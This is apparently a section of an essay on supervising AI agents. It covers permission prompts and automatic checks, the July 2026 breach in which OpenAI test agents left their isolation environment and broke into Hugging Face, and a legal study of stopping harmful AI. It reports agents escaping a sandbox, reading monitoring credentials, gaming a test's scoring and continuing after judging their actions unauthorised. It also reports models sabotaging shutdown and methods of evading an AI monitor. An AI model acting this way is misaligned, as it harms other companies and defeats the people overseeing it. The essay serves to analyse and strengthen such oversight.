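Many coding agents can ask for permission before each command, which would have given Crane a chance to refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

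An experiment by Anthropic is more informative. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They also got worse as they went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, in which an AI model reviews each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The published totals imply this breakdown:

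| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers' misses had been independent of the automatic check's, about 100 dangerous commands would have gotten past both. The actual number was 110, so the correlation between their misses was low, at about 0.09. Yet adding the testers to the automatic check caught only six more commands, because reviewers who miss 86% of dangerous commands add little even when their mistakes are nearly independent of the check's.

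Anthropic was promoting the automatic check, so it had an interest in this result. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and engineers guarding their company's data might be more careful. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more alert than people normally are.

The automatic check has limits too. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with attacks designed to evade it, and it missed 12% before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Those attacks are a better guide to how the check would perform against an AI deliberately hiding its actions. An agent and an AI model that checks it might also share blind spots, particularly if the same company trained both.

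People supervise agents differently as they gain experience over weeks and months. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a summary of another Anthropic study posted by CFA UK, reports that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. This is reasonable for an agent that spends an hour writing code, since the user can read the code before anyone runs it. It would not have saved PocketOS's database, because few people could notice and interrupt a deletion within nine seconds.

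Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks disabled, and that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the program to stop asking permission for a type of command.

People seem to pay more attention when the agent asks them to approve a whole plan. They reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections may concern style or cost rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. An organisation could therefore ask its staff to approve a few large decisions and leave routine commands to automatic limits, much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

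Anthropic made the automatic check the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Its results suggest that human review will work only if approval requests are rare and the reviewer has time to examine them.

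### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test. The environment had a restricted connection to other computers, so it was not air-gapped.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026):

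| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents communicating and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after the agents cause an internal outage |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the affected system, and testing resumes |
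| 11 July | Agents begin running their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |

The people who handled the July outage did not know what the other team had seen in May. Like the engineers at Petro Rabigh, they repaired the visible fault and restarted. About eight weeks passed between the first observation and the decision to stop the tests, and almost all of that time was spent understanding the problem.

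OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face's own security team and AI agents with detecting and stopping the activity there. By then, according to Axios, OpenAI's agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords, but nobody can undo the copying of private information the way Railway restored a database. The agents also read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A company that relies on monitoring to detect a misbehaving agent needs to prevent the agent from accessing the monitoring system.

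OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. It deactivated the research model mainly responsible, restricted access to it, and delayed some training and the release of its next model, Astra. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, sees the break-in as evidence against fears of AI with its own goals. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion the day after OpenAI's disclosure, he argues that the AI escaped, finished its assigned task and reported its results. He blames the people who removed the safeguards and told it to look for ways to break in.

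Some later evidence supports him. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had run every destructive cloud command only as a simulation. OpenAI found that the agents were largely trying to satisfy the test's scoring system. But it also found that some had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering access for the group. Some continued after reasoning that their actions might be unauthorised, OpenAI found. It now describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

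Kaplan is probably right that the agents showed no wish for freedom or power for its own sake. This makes little difference to the case for safeguards, because Hugging Face needed the same defences whatever the agents were pursuing. Kaplan calls an AI's failure to carry out its user's intentions a bug, but this kind of bug can lead an agent to break into another company's systems. Training may have made the problem worse, since OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for reaching an answer by unintended methods.

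### How often anything stops a harmful AI

In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the law professor Oren Perez examined 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms involving AI. He found that nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, or about 80%.

Perez started with the 1,480 incidents in the database in May 2026, dating back to 2003, and used 80 to develop a classification method. Claude and OpenAI's Codex, AI models from rival companies, then independently classified the other 1,400. Perez excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. The models agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system in about 80% of the remaining incidents, and Perez settled disagreements by rules fixed in advance. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed and changed five of the classifications, so some errors probably remain.

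The 80% figure doesn't measure how often people fail to stop misbehaving AI systems, because the database collects things that went wrong and is unlikely to include a faulty system that an operator switched off before it did harm. Most entries concern problems such as deepfakes, misinformation and biased classification. Only 120 involve systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, including self-driving cars and robots as well as software agents, and 32% of those were stopped.

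Perez also counts a stop only if it interrupts the harm or the system's continued use. By that rule, the PocketOS deletion would probably count as unstopped, because it finished before anyone could react, even though the company later got its data back. The figure is therefore evidence about prevention and interruption, but little evidence about how much people can repair.

Institutions such as companies, regulators, courts and service providers made 209 of the 241 stops, and automatic cut-offs inside the system made the other 32. Perez judged that a stop would have been possible in principle in every incident. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had the means to stop the system but did not use it. In the other 632, either the technology or the legal authority was missing. For most kinds of harm, legal authority was missing more often than technology, but for the more autonomous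 systems, technology was what was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

Telling an agent to accept being stopped does not reliably fill that gap. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so they could finish a task. Most became more likely to resist when the researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the standing rules that are supposed to outrank a user's messages. These tests were artificial, and resistance was much less common in more realistic ones. Perez also describes the opposite failure, in which an agent shut itself down and handed over its privileges to a stranger posing as its owner, so an agent that obeys every stop command is safe only if the system checks who sent the command.

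Stopping one part of a system may also leave the rest running. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so shutting down one would have achieved little. Perez therefore wants a legal duty to maintain the means to stop an agent at several points, such as the model, its connections to other software and the computers it runs on. Perez also wants public authorities to have emergency power over the underlying infrastructure, and investigators to have a right to the evidence they need. Of the 40 laws, standards and company policies Perez reviewed, only seven contain a binding requirement to be able to stop a system or service.

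None of these stops would undo what an agent had already done, such as sending a payment or changing a record. Perez therefore also proposes backup arrangements that do not depend on AI, for when a stop fails or comes too late. Manual controls and isolated copies of data are examples. PocketOS had no recent copy that it knew was out of the agent's reach, and its customers had to improvise a manual booking system while people waited for their cars.
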